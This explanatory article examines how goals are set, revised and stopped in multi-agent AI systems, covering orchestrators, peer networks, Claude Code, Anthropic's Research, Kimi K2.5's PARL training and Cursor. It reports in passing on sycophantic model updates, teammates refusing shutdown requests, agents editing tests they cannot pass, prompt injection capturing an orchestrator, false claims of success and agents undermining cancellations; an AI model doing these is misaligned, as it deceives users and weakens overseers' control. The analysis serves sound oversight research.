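# Setting and revising goals in AI agent systems with a central orchestrator or a peer network

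## Where a goal sits in a system of several agents

An AI agent is a language model that follows instructions by acting over many steps with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. Developers often assign several agents to one job because a single model can process only a limited amount of text at once and because several agents can work at the same time. A system's topology is the pattern of who may instruct or message whom. In one common pattern, a single agent, the orchestrator, holds the overall objective, divides it and assigns the parts to subagents (also called workers). The subagents get their objectives from the orchestrator rather than from a person. The main alternative is a peer network, in which agents of equal standing coordinate through messages or shared files without an appointed leader.

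The choice between a central orchestrator and a peer network affects speed and cost. It also affects goal control, which is the ability to set a system's objective, change it later and stop the system from pursuing it.

### One report, five agents

Suppose a town council wants a ten-page report on whether to close its high street to cars, and gives the job to five agents.

In a star arrangement, the system has one orchestrator and four subagents. The council's clerk types the request to the orchestrator, which splits it into traffic counts, shop takings, legal powers and the experience of other towns. The orchestrator then writes each subagent a delegation message, the text in which one agent gives another its objective, limits and expected output. The subagents work without communicating with each other and send their results to the orchestrator, which assembles the report.

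In a peer network, the same five agents find the clerk's request in a shared file. They draw up a task list, and each claims a task. Agents whose findings conflict write to each other, and all five edit the same draft.

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes a topology as a graph, with agents as points and communication links as lines. A star of *n* agents, in which every link connects to the orchestrator, has *n* − 1 links. A network in which any agent may message any other has *n*(*n* − 1)/2. With five agents, the star has 4 links and the network has 10. With 20 agents, the star has 19 and the network has 190, so a person who wants to follow every conversation has far more to read in the network.

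Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, offers something close to each arrangement. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes the one with a central orchestrator. Claude, the company's model, writes a delegation message, and the subagent normally starts from that message without seeing the user's conversation. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental mode, off by default, that is closer to a peer network. "Teammates" share a task list, claim work from it and write to one another's mailboxes, though one session stays the lead throughout.

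### Four places to put a goal

Suppose the council wants the report to be neutral. That goal can sit in any of four places, and its location determines who can change it.

| Where the goal sits | Who can edit it | When an edit takes effect | Which agents it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Whoever trains the model | When a changed model goes into service | Every agent that runs on that model |
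| Standing instructions | Users, administrators, developers | Often when an agent next starts | Every agent that loads them |
| Plans and delegation messages | The delegating agent, sometimes a person | When the recipient reads the next message | The recipient, and agents below it if it passes the change on |
| Shared state | Any person or agent with write access | When an agent next reads the file or runs the test | Every agent that relies on it |

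A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, fix its dispositions before anyone gives it a task. Developers can't write a goal directly into the weights. They train towards a goal and then check the result, which may differ from what they wanted. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI's written specification for its models had a section against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

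OpenAI began to restore the earlier version on 28 April. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) quotes a 29 April post in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that free users had the old model back and paid users were still waiting. This was an easy case because a better version already existed; otherwise, the developer has to train one. Changing the weights is slow, but it affects every agent that runs on the model. If all five of the council's agents run on one model, a slant in its weights appears in all five, whatever the topology.

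Standing instructions are text that an agent receives at the start of every job. OpenAI's first remedy for the flattery was to change such instructions. The software developer Willison (2025) recorded on his blog that an OpenAI employee had announced an overnight change to the system prompt, the developer's text that the model reads before the user's. Claude Code keeps much of its standing text in files called CLAUDE.md. Anthropic explains that users write their own, teams share one for a project, and an IT department can impose one on a whole organisation.

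A session reads such a file when it starts. According to Anthropic's support pages, it picks up later edits only if the user compacts the conversation into a summary or opens the file through the memory command. Otherwise, the edits take effect in the next session. Most subagents also load the CLAUDE.md files, but two built-in ones for research and planning skip them, so Anthropic advises users to restate any rule those two must follow when asking for the delegation. Claude treats the files' contents "as context, not enforced configuration", in the words of Anthropic's documentation. A user who wants to block an action outright needs a hook, an ordinary program that runs before the agent's tool does.

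A delegation message has a much narrower reach. In Claude Code, the delegating model writes it even when the user has asked for a particular subagent by name, so the agent working on shop takings receives a paraphrase of the clerk's wishes. If the orchestrator leaves out the word "neutral" and no standing instruction supplies it, the agent does not receive that instruction. Anthropic's research system depends heavily on objectives that a lead agent writes for others. Corrections take effect faster here than in the other places. A subagent accepts later messages from the agent that launched it as ordinary direction, including changes mid-task, and the user can also open its transcript and write to it. Changes to the orchestrator's plan take effect more slowly because they alter future delegations, while subagents already at work keep their old messages.

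When a subagent delegates in turn, it creates a delegation chain in which each agent paraphrases the goal again. Alenezi (2026), in *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems*, lists "command distortion" among the failures of layered systems and compares it to the game of telephone. He proposes sending the original intent down the chain with a signature and checking the lowest-level work against the top-level goal from time to time.

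Shared state means the files, task lists, tests and message boards that several agents read and write. Besides recording the work, it can set a goal as firmly as any instruction. Suppose the council's system includes a test that passes when the draft has ten pages and twenty references. Agents that work until the test passes will produce ten pages and twenty references, whether or not the draft is neutral. A scorer, a program that grades the result, has the same effect. Task status also affects what agents work on. In Claude Code's teams, nobody can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete, and Anthropic warns that teammates sometimes forget to mark work as done, which leaves the dependent tasks stuck.

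Shared state is awkward because the agents can often edit it. An agent that cannot pass a test may be able to change the test, which changes the objective for everyone else who uses it. A subtler problem is goal drift, in which an agent's behaviour moves away from the objective it was given. An agent that reads the record of another agent's drifting behaviour can inherit the drift, an effect that researchers have looked for in trading simulations.

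The goals in these four places can conflict. The weights may incline the model to please, the standing instructions may require neutrality, the delegation message may assign it the case for closure, and the test may measure page count. A diagram of the topology doesn't show which of these goals prevails.

### Setting, revising and stopping

Goal control bundles together three operations that a design can handle unequally well.

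Setting the goal is easy in the star because the clerk tells only one agent. In the peer network, it is about as easy if the agents share a brief, but tedious if the clerk has to write to all five.

Now suppose that halfway through, the council decides it wants a cost estimate instead of a verdict. In the star, the clerk again tells the orchestrator, but four subagents are working on the old objective and cannot see the clerk's conversation. The clerk has the advantage of telling only one agent, but the revision takes full effect only after the orchestrator has accurately passed it on in four new messages. In the peer network, the clerk can edit the brief once, and each agent gets the new goal when it next reads the file, though it may not read it again. Sending messages avoids that uncertainty, but in Claude Code's teams the sender has to write to each recipient because there is no way to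 address everyone at once.

The lead of a Claude Code team can ask a teammate to shut down, but the teammate may refuse and explain why. The user can stop a selected teammate directly by pressing a key. Anthropic states that a subagent that Claude stopped will start again if Claude sends it a message, but Claude Code refuses to deliver such a message to a subagent that the user stopped.

A system can handle one operation well and another badly. If four subagents receive fixed instructions and cannot receive later messages, setting their goal and terminating them are both simple, but revising the goal means discarding their work and starting over. In Claude Code's teams, by contrast, a person can redirect any member mid-task, but stopping the whole session and resuming it later works poorly because teammates that ran inside the main terminal are not restored. The lead may then keep messaging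 teammates that no longer exist.

Changing an agent's task is also different from expanding its permissions. In Claude Code, a message from another agent can change a subagent's task, but it cannot change the subagent's permission settings or count as the user's approval. A faulty orchestrator can therefore assign its subagents the wrong tasks, but it cannot give them permissions the user withheld through messages alone.

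### Between the star and the network

Few real systems are a pure star or a pure network. A star becomes a tree when a subagent acts as a sub-planner with subagents of its own. Claude Code allows three layers below the main conversation by default. A peer network can include an arbiter, an agent that assigns no work but decides when two peers disagree about a figure. A script can also hold the plan instead of an agent. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* lists this option alongside subagents and teams.

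Researchers do not always classify agent systems the same way. In *InconLens*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) distinguish centralised, decentralised, hierarchical and shared message pool systems. In the last type, agents read from and write to a common space. Their example is MetaGPT, whose agents play the product manager, architect and engineers of a software firm. Qi and colleagues classify MetaGPT as a hybrid because centrally fixed procedures constrain what the role-players do. Both descriptions are fair, since the first concerns how messages travel and the second concerns where authority comes from, which matters more for goal control.

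An agent can also gain authority that nobody assigned to it. Suppose one of the council's five peers opens the shared file first and writes the whole task list. The others claim tasks from it, and the agent that wrote it answers their questions. That agent now directs the other four, even though all five are still formally equal.

A system's designed topology, which the developer drew and the configuration permits, can differ from its operating topology, which is who actually instructs whom in a given run and who acts on those instructions. Ordinary software behaviour can cause this. For example, when a user has switched on agent teams in Claude Code, a subagent that Claude names usually launches as a teammate without a confirmation prompt, so Anthropic warns that teams can form when nobody asked for one. A user who does ask for a team may get subagents instead.

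Approval steps can mislead in the same way. When a teammate that starts in planning mode sends its finished plan to the lead for approval, Claude Code approves it immediately without the lead reviewing it, although the step looks like a checkpoint on a diagram. Permission prompts for individual edits and commands still apply. To change the goal of a running system, a person has to reach the agent that the others are actually following, and can identify it from the record of messages and actions.

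### One place to correct, one place to fail

There are two opposed claims about the orchestrator. One is that it lets people correct the system in one place. The clerk has one agent to address, one plan to read and one agent to hold accountable for the delegation messages. Similarly, Alenezi finds that swarms, in which agents bid for tasks or take them over when confident, are adaptable but harder to govern and predict.

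The other claim is that the orchestrator can also misdirect the whole system. If it misreads the request, or hidden instructions in a web page take control of it, four subagents will do careful work on the wrong task. Alenezi calls the orchestrator a "critical single point of failure", a component whose error, loss or capture is enough to make the whole system fail. Qi and colleagues call it a potential single point of failure. Both reasonably present the weakness as a consequence of the design, but this doesn't establish how often the failure happens or how bad it is.

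The claims can both be true, since both follow from the fact that everyone takes their objective from one agent, but they lead to different advice for someone building a system. Which advice is better depends on how faithfully an orchestrator relays a correction, whether its subagents can notice a bad objective and object to it, and whether peers catch one another's errors or copy them. A system without an orchestrator may also still depend on a single component. If five peers all work to satisfy the same scorer, a mistake in the scorer can misdirect all five.

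## Anthropic's research system, where a lead agent writes the objectives

Anthropic's Research feature, which answers questions by searching the web, Google Workspace and other connected sources, is close to a pure star network. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) explains how it works. The orchestrator, called the lead agent, turns the user's request into objectives for the agents that search, and those objectives have to preserve what the user wanted.

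### One query from start to finish

Suppose the council's clerk types this request: "We are a town of 30,000 people. What happened to shop takings in towns of under 50,000 that closed their high street to cars? Use figures from councils or academic studies, not campaign groups."

The lead agent first plans its approach by judging how complex the question is, which tools suit it and how many subagents to create, and by defining a role for each subagent. It then saves the plan to an external memory so that the plan isn't lost when the text available to the lead exceeds 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the system cuts some of it off. If the cut removed the clerk's own wording, the lead would have only its plan to work from.

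The lead then writes each subagent a delegation message, typically starting three to five subagents at once. Each subagent runs its own searches, assesses the results, adjusts its next query and sends its findings back. The lead waits for the whole batch, combines the findings and decides whether it has enough. If it doesn't, it creates more subagents or changes its strategy. Once the lead has enough, the system passes the report and documents to a separate citation agent, which finds the passages that support each claim. The clerk then receives the finished report.

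In the workflow Anthropic describes, the clerk has no role between the question and the report. There is no step for approving the plan or reading a delegation message before the searches begin.

### What reaches a subagent

Each subagent has a separate context, which is the text the model can read as it works. Anthropic doesn't state whether a Research subagent sees the user's own words, but in its advice on delegation it assumes that the lead's message contains most of what the subagent needs.

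The current documentation for Claude Code is more explicit. An ordinary subagent starts without the user's conversation, the files Claude has already read, or the notes Claude keeps between sessions. It also has no tool for asking the user questions, so if it can't tell whether "towns" includes small cities, it may have to guess or ask the parent agent that launched it. The parent agent receives only the subagent's final message, not its searches or intermediate results.

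The isolation is sometimes useful. For an unbiased evaluation, Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends a subagent that has not seen the discussion. A reviewer that doesn't know which answer the user wants can't lean towards it.

Claude Code now has an alternative for tasks that need more background, called a fork, which is a subagent that inherits the entire conversation. By default, Claude can start one on its own. A fork would receive the clerk's exact wording, along with any mistakes Claude had already made. Claude Code and Research are separate products, though, so this doesn't establish that Research uses forks.

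### Early failures and the edits that fixed them

Anthropic's early agents created 50 subagents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist and distracted one another with updates. Human testers also noticed that the agents tended to choose content farms, sites built to rank well in search engines, over better sources such as academic papers.

At first, Anthropic let the lead agent delegate with short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The instruction was loose enough to cover all three searches.

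The engineers ran simulations with the system's exact prompts and tools, watched the agents step by step and then rewrote the prompts. They taught the lead that each subagent needs four things:

- an objective
- an output format
- guidance on tools and sources
- clear task boundaries

They also gave the lead rules for matching effort to the question. A simple factual query gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison might get two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research can have more than ten subagents with clearly divided responsibilities. They added guidance on source quality to deal with the content farms.

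This is good evidence that an orchestrator lets people correct a system in one place. By editing the lead agent's standing instructions, Anthropic changed the delegation messages the lead wrote from then on. But Anthropic also found that small changes to the lead could alter the subagents' behaviour unpredictably. Edits also take effect gradually, because Anthropic runs the old and new versions side by side and shifts traffic over slowly to avoid disrupting agents in the middle of a job.

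Anthropic gives no before-and-after figures for the delegation rules, so it is harder to tell how much each edit helped. It does mention that an early prompt change might raise success from 30% to 80%, which is why about 20 test queries were enough at first.

A rule in a prompt also depends on the model following it. Claude Code has a firmer safeguard against runaway delegation. In ordinary sessions, Anthropic's software refuses to start another subagent once 20 are running. Claude could still use 50 in succession, because there is no limit on the total.

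### A constraint lost in delegation

For the clerk's question, the lead might write a subagent this message:

> Find out what happened to shop takings after high streets closed to cars. Use council figures or academic studies, not campaign groups. Be thorough.

The objective looks reasonable because it has the right subject and keeps the rule about sources, but it omits the limit of 50,000 people. The subagent could search carefully, find several studies of large cities and accurately report that takings rose in most of them. The lead would have trouble spotting the error because the subagent's summary might not mention the size of any place, and the lead doesn't see the searches that would reveal it.

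A better message would use all four parts:

> **Objective:** Find measured changes in shop takings in towns of under 50,000 people that closed their high street to cars. The findings are for a town of 30,000, so leave out larger places even if their data are better.
>
> **Output:** Write one line per town, with its population, the dates compared, the change in takings and a link to the source.
>
> **Sources:** Use council reports and academic studies. Do not use figures from campaign groups.
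>
> **Boundaries:** Cover Britain and Ireland only, because another subagent has the rest of Europe. Stop at eight towns. If you find fewer than three, report that instead of widening the search.

The population appears in the objective so that the subagent knows what to look for, and again in the output so that the lead can check that it did so. The explanation about the town of 30,000 also helps with borderline cases, such as a town that has just grown past the limit. Lecture slides from UT Austin draw a similar contrast between vague and bounded delegation, and their bounded example also has a stopping rule of at most five claims from three sources.

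All of this depends on the lead identifying the population limit as important. Research has only one hand-off between the lead and a searching subagent, while a longer delegation chain has more hand-offs where a constraint can be lost.

### The gain and what it cost

A system with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. This is a relative gain, so if the single agent had scored 40 out of 100, the multi-agent system would have scored about 76. Anthropic publishes neither the underlying scores nor the number of queries.

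One task was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched for them one by one and failed. This task is close to ideal for a star, because an agent looking up one company's board doesn't need information about another's.

Anthropic uses another model to score research outputs for factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. An answer about the wrong size of town could score well on most of these. Only the completeness score, which measures whether the answer addresses everything the user requested, seems likely to reveal the error.

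In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many, so moving from one agent to several nearly quadruples token use. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic says multi-agent systems succeed mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2% figure therefore shows that the multi-agent system as a whole worked better, but not how much of the gain came from dividing the work rather than doing more of it.

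In 2025, Anthropic considered most coding a worse fit than research because fewer parts of it can be done in parallel. But Cursor, which makes a code editor, has since organised large coding projects around planners and workers.

### Steering through the plan

The clerk could have caught the missing population limit by reading the plan. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests a prototype called AMBIPOM that lets users check the plan in this way. Its planner, which acts as the orchestrator, turns a question into a graph. Each box is a subtask for one of four agents, which handle code, mathematics, web search and everyday reasoning. Each arrow carries one subtask's output to another.

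The user sees a chat panel beside the graph. The planner rewrites the whole plan or only a selected part, depending on which the user comments on. The user can also edit boxes and arrows by hand, or have the model split a box in two or merge several into one.

Thirteen volunteers from an American industrial research lab tried to repair plans that could contain errors and then produce the right answer. All of them used language models daily or constantly. The questions included the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books and the distance between two basketball players' birthplaces. Each participant answered four questions with AMBIPOM and four with a simpler version that allowed only comments on the whole plan and basic manual edits.

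The extra controls didn't improve the results. Participants succeeded on 71.2% of tasks with the simpler version and 63.5% with the full one. With 52 attempts on each version, the difference is four successes, too few to show that the controls did harm. In the simpler version, participants rated manual edits as closer to their intentions than written comments (6.4 against 5.6 out of 7), but also as more mental work. One participant compared asking for a new plan to rolling dice.

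A result from He and colleagues is more worrying for goal control. Participants inspected intermediate results early in a session, but as they grew tired they accepted plausible ones without checking. These were experienced users with short plans, so a clerk with a longer plan and other work would probably check less.

The researchers also tested the planner without human participants. They damaged 200 correct plans in various ways to create 1,150 repair tasks, each with written feedback describing the fix. On the mathematics tasks, plans that the planner had rewritten in full gave the right answer 84% of the time. When it rewrote only a selected part without seeing the rest, 54.5% of the plans gave the right answer, counting only revisions that fitted back into the plan. Letting it see the full plan raised this to 65.7%. Partial rewriting protected the rest of the plan from unwanted changes,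 but a planner that sees only a fragment has the same problem as a subagent whose delegation message has too little detail.

The main experiments used GPT-4o as the planner, and newer models make fewer of these mistakes. In a supplementary test on 200 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and GPT-5-mini produced 5. Most of the faults were bad connections between subtasks or mismatched inputs and outputs. A plan with none of these faults can still be based on a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

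### Changing the plan or changing the goal

On paper, editing a plan changes only the means. He and colleagues define the first plan as a product of the user's question *Q* and the available agents *A*. A revision starts from that plan and the user's change, Δ. In simplified form:

*P*₀ = planner(*Q*, *A*)

*P*′ = update(*P*₀, Δ)

The question doesn't appear in the second line. The study also gave participants no reason to change it, since their job was to answer the question they received.

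An edit can change the goal because the agents carrying out the plan work from their own subtasks. AMBIPOM's planning prompt forbids subtasks from referring to "the original question" and requires each to be complete in itself. One question in the study was about average tuition for resident students at the top five universities on the West Coast. If a user changed "resident" to "non-resident" in the search subtask, the agents would answer a different question.

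But the original would still be in the conversation. When the user next commented on the whole plan, the planner would receive both the conversation history and the edited plan, and it might restore "resident". The researchers did not test this, but it follows from where the system keeps the two goals. Someone who wants to change the goal should restate the question as well as edit the plan.

### Subagents already at work

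The clerk might decide, while the subagents are searching, that the council needs visitor numbers instead of takings. In the 2025 version of Research, the lead had to wait for the current batch of subagents to finish before it could act on this change. Anthropic acknowledged that the lead could not steer subagents in the meantime and that one slow search could hold up the whole system. It expected to let agents run without this waiting eventually, although this would make them harder to coordinate.

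AMBIPOM avoids part of the problem by letting users run one subtask at a time, inspect its output, then edit the subtask and rerun it. He et al. did not test changes to an agent in the middle of a subtask.

Claude Code has gone further by letting subagents accept corrections and run in the background by default, so the user can tell Claude about a change while they work. An agent that is writing a response finishes it before reading new messages, so a correction may still have to wait. Claude can also resume most subagents, with their full history, after they have reported. A subagent that had already finished with takings could therefore receive the clerk's change and look for visitor numbers in the same towns without starting again.

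The lead still has to judge when the new goal has been met. Anthropic warns that in Claude Code's experimental teams, the lead sometimes decides the team has finished while tasks remain, and the user has to tell it to keep going.

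## Kimi K2.5, where only the orchestrator was trained

Anthropic's engineers rewrote their lead agent's prompt after it created 50 subagents for a simple query. Moonshot AI tackled a similar problem by changing what it rewarded during training. Its model Kimi K2.5 has a mode called Agent Swarm, in which it runs as an orchestrator with subagents. The orchestrator learned when and how to delegate, so much of that behaviour is stored in its weights, which can't be edited the way a prompt can.

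The Kimi Team's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains the method. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), calls K2.5 the most openly documented industrial example of trained orchestration among the systems it covers. The survey takes Claude Code's documentation as evidence that Claude can delegate, but not that Anthropic trained it to delegate in this way.

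### How the orchestrator creates a subagent

The orchestrator can search the web, browse and run code. It can also delegate. It uses `create_subagent` to name a new agent and write a system prompt setting the agent's role, capabilities and boundaries, then uses `assign_task` to send that agent a job. The subagent works in its own context and returns a single message.

For the council's report, the orchestrator might create a "retail analyst for small towns", ask it for figures on shop takings, and later give it another job. The orchestrator controls more of the goal this way than it would through a delegation message alone, because it also writes the subagent's standing instructions. Anything it leaves out of those instructions can affect every job the analyst gets.

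### Training one agent and freezing the rest

Moonshot calls its method parallel-agent reinforcement learning, or PARL. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a reward scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Kimi K2.5* describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. The orchestrator gets a task that is hard for one agent to finish in the steps allowed, such as searching many separate sources. The prompt doesn't tell it to split the work.
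2. It works alone or creates subagents. The subagents run on fixed copies of models from earlier in training, small ones at first and larger ones later.
3. The orchestrator uses their results to produce an answer, and the reward scores the attempt.
4. Moonshot compares several attempts at the same task and updates only the orchestrator's weights.

The comparison determines how much credit each attempt gets:

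*A*ⱼ = *r*(*x*, *y*ⱼ) − *r̄*(*x*)

Here *x* is the task, *y*ⱼ is attempt *j*, *r* is its reward, *r̄* is the average reward across the attempts, and *A*ⱼ is the resulting credit. If four attempts score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, so the best attempt gets a credit of +0.4 and the worst gets −0.4. Training makes the orchestrator's text from the best attempt more likely and its text from the worst less likely, and limits how far each update can move the model.

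That text includes the delegation messages. A message gets credit when the whole attempt scores well, even if the message misstated what the user wanted. If the scorer doesn't check whether towns have fewer than 50,000 people, this credit gives the orchestrator no particular incentive to pass on that limit.

Moonshot froze the subagents for two reasons. First, a shared result is a poor guide to which agents did good work. If three subagents find accurate figures but a fourth misreads a table and the report fails, training all four on that result would penalise the three that were right. Second, training the subagents too would make learning unstable, because the orchestrator would be learning to manage agents whose behaviour changed with every update. PARL avoids both problems by treating a subagent's answer as information for the orchestrator to use, like a web page.

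### What each part of the reward pays for

The reward *r* has three parts:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = λ₁ · *parallel* + λ₂ · *finish* + *perf*(*x*, *y*)

The symbol *y* stands for the solution to task *x*.

- *Parallel* pays the orchestrator for creating subagents. Without it, training can settle into what Moonshot calls "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does everything itself.
- *Finish* pays for subtasks that subagents complete. It discourages the orchestrator from collecting the first payment by creating lots of subagents with no sensible division of work.
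- *Perf* pays for the success and quality of the final solution.

The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ weight the first two reward terms. Moonshot reduces both to zero over the course of training, so eventually the reward depends only on the solution.

As an invented example, suppose λ₁ and λ₂ both start at 0.2. An orchestrator that writes the council's report alone earns 0.6 for quality and nothing else. Another uses four subagents and earns the full 1 on both *parallel* and *finish*, but its report earns only 0.5 for quality. Its total is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.9, so early training favours splitting the work. Once the bonuses reach zero, working alone earns more, 0.6 against 0.5. The bonuses therefore give the orchestrator a chance to practise delegation, but it will keep delegating only if it learns to produce better reports that way than by working alone.

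Moonshot also limits the length of an attempt in "critical steps", which measure how long the work takes when agents run at the same time:

critical steps = Σ [*m*(*t*) + max *s*(*i*, *t*)]

The sum covers every stage *t* of the attempt. In each stage, the orchestrator takes *m*(*t*) steps and subagent *i* takes *s*(*i*, *t*) steps. A stage's critical steps are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch four subagents that need 10, 12, 15 and 40 steps, the stage has 41 critical steps, although the agents take 78 in total. Splitting the longest job into two jobs of 20 steps reduces the critical steps to 21. Adding ten subagents with trivial jobs does not reduce them.

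### The gains depend on the baseline

*Kimi K2.5* compares the swarm with the same model working alone and with other companies' models:

| Test | K2.5 swarm | K2.5 alone | Best other model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 78.4% | 60.6% | GPT-5.2 Pro, 77.9% |
| WideSearch | 79.0% | 72.7% | Claude Opus 4.5, 76.2% |
| Moonshot's in-house swarm test | 58.3% | 41.6% | Claude Opus 4.5, 45.8% |

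WideSearch tests broad information gathering, and its score penalises both wrong and missing items. The single agent took 3 to 4.5 times as long as the swarm to reach a given score. Moonshot designed the in-house test to reward splitting up work, so the large gain there is unsurprising.

The 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp overstates the swarm's advantage. In the 60.6% single-agent baseline, any attempt that outgrew the model's context counted as a failure. When Moonshot let the single agent discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the swarm.

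The table also doesn't isolate the effect of PARL, since it has no swarm with an untrained orchestrator. Accuracy and the use of parallel subagents both rose during training, which suggests the orchestrator was learning something useful. But some of the final gain probably comes from having more agents. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take 15 steps, while each subagent could take up to 100.

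Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* also names PARL as the training method for Kimi K2.6, whose swarm can have 300 subagents and take 4,000 steps, up from K2.5's 100 and 1,500. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* still names PARL now that the feature runs on Kimi K3. With K2.6, Moonshot previewed "claw groups", in which people and agents work as a team. The model assigns the tasks there too, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight Kimi K2.6 takes on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6*.

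### What the subagents keep

During PARL, the orchestrator learns when to divide a task, how many subagents to use and what to tell them. PARL does not train the subagents, so they keep their dispositions from earlier training, including their readiness to follow instructions.

In the finished product, the orchestrator and its subagents may be the same model. A caption in *Kimi K2.5* describes the subagents in its tests as "K2.5-based" but doesn't specify whether they run on the final weights. If they do, the two roles differ only in their instructions and tools. "Only the orchestrator was trained" would then mean that only that role earned the reward, although the resulting changes would be present in every agent.

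Freezing the subagents also doesn't make them sceptical of the orchestrator. In one published run, the user asked for a web page about 24 hours of video-game footage, and the orchestrator gave each of 32 videos to a separate subagent. One subagent apparently treated the orchestrator as its user, since its reasoning about the orchestrator's message began with "The user wants me to analyze" the video.

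### What an instruction can still change

Moonshot measured task performance and speed but did not test whether people could revise the swarm's goal, so several answers below are inferences from the design.

| Desired change | How to make it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Give a subagent a new role or its next task | The orchestrator writes a new system prompt or assignment | Moonshot's published tools |
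| Change when the orchestrator delegates | Edit its standing instructions | One published run, described below |
| Redirect a subagent already at work | Wait for it to finish, or stop it and start again | Inference from the published tools |
| Remove the orchestrator's general tendency to split work | Train the orchestrator again | Inference |
| Make subagents question bad objectives more reliably | Train the subagents' model again | Inference |

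The video run provides the evidence for the second row. In its reasoning, the orchestrator cited a rule from a file of standing instructions, which was to use parallel subagents for videos of 25 megabytes or more. All 32 videos were larger, so it created 32 subagents. The training also favored using subagents. A rule such as "never use more than two subagents" would be a harder test because it would conflict with that training, but Moonshot doesn't report one. K2.5 scored 75.6% on AdvancedIF, a general test of instruction-following, so it might not always follow even a clear rule.

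Another result in the same report gives some reason to expect trained habits to persist after the conditions that produced them change, though it concerns the length of reasoning rather than delegation. Moonshot found that models trained under strict limits on reasoning length often kept their reasoning short even when they were later allowed more. It responded by alternating between limited and unlimited phases during training.

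Changing the goal halfway through also looks awkward. The orchestrator can put a new objective in its next assignments, but the two published tools don't let it message a subagent that is already working. As Moonshot describes the training, each attempt has one task *x* throughout, so the reward never specifically reinforces dropping an old objective and passing on a new one. The orchestrator might still do this well if its general instruction-following carries over.

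Retraining is slower than any of these edits. KDnuggets' *I Tried Kimi Agent and Here's What I Found* dates K2.5 to 27 January 2026 and K2.6 to 20 April, about 12 weeks apart. The software vendor Verdent says the two models share an architecture and attributes the difference to further training, though Moonshot hasn't disclosed what changed. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes an October model that is a further-trained version of July's K3. A targeted correction might take less time than a full release, but it would still require new weights.

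K2.5's weights are also public. Anyone with enough computing power can retrain them, which gives outsiders a form of control over the model's goals that they lack with a closed model. But Moonshot can't correct the copies other people already run unless those people install its fix.

### Training the whole team instead

The alternative is to train all the agents together on a shared reward. Let *J* be the average reward, θ the orchestrator's weights and φ the subagents' weights, with φ₀ as their frozen values:

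PARL: maximise *J*(θ, φ₀) by changing θ

Joint training: maximise *J*(θ, φ) by changing θ and φ

Training the subagents jointly with the orchestrator could improve teamwork, which depends on both. A subagent could learn to report uncertainty in a form the orchestrator can use, or to warn another subagent before editing a file they are both working on. PARL trains only the orchestrator, which can at best learn to work around subagents that do neither.

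In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (August 2025), the research organisation Epoch AI made the broader prediction that models trained to coordinate would replace hand-written roles, because agents that know the task can better decide how many subagents to create and how to resolve conflicts. Five months later, Moonshot did half of this with K2.5 by training only the agent that divides the work. But Epoch AI gave an argument without an experiment, and Moonshot didn't compare its swarm with a jointly trained one. Joint training probably helps least in web searches, where subagents rarely interfere with one another, and most when subagents edit the same code.

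The argument against joint training is that agents also learn cooperative habits that can be unwanted in later jobs. A shared reward reinforces whatever helps the team succeed, such as sharing information, accepting other agents' requests and covering for a failed agent. Each agent keeps these habits in its weights, even for jobs where its developer wants it to work alone. Supposedly isolated agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI has proposed that habits from sanctioned multi-agent training had carried over to them. An agent that has learned to keep the team's work going might also undermine human control by helping another agent finish a task that a person has just cancelled.

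This worry is plausible, but it depends on what the training rewards. Developers could include tasks in which a person changes the goal halfway through, and reward the team only if every agent switches. Joint training would then teach the subagents to respond to correction too, which PARL cannot do while they stay frozen. Orchestrator-only training has the advantage when the roles run on separate weights, because a developer can correct the orchestrator without altering the subagents. If every agent runs on the same weights, that advantage mostly disappears.

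## Cursor's change from equal agents to planners and workers

Whereas Moonshot began with an orchestrator and trained it, the code-editor company Cursor began with a group of AI agents that had no leader. In late 2025, its engineer Wilson Lin set that group to work building a web browser. The agents made little progress, and after several redesigns he settled on a hierarchy of planners and workers. He describes the change in two company posts, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) and *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026).

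Before this, Lin had tried a single agent. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to plan a browser engine, the part of a browser that turns a page's code into what the reader sees, and repeatedly told it to "keep going". It lost track of its work and often announced success when it was far from finished. Next he had an agent map out which tasks depended on which, and started other agents on those tasks by hand. This was faster, but the work was hardly better because the agents couldn't talk to each other or give feedback on the whole project.

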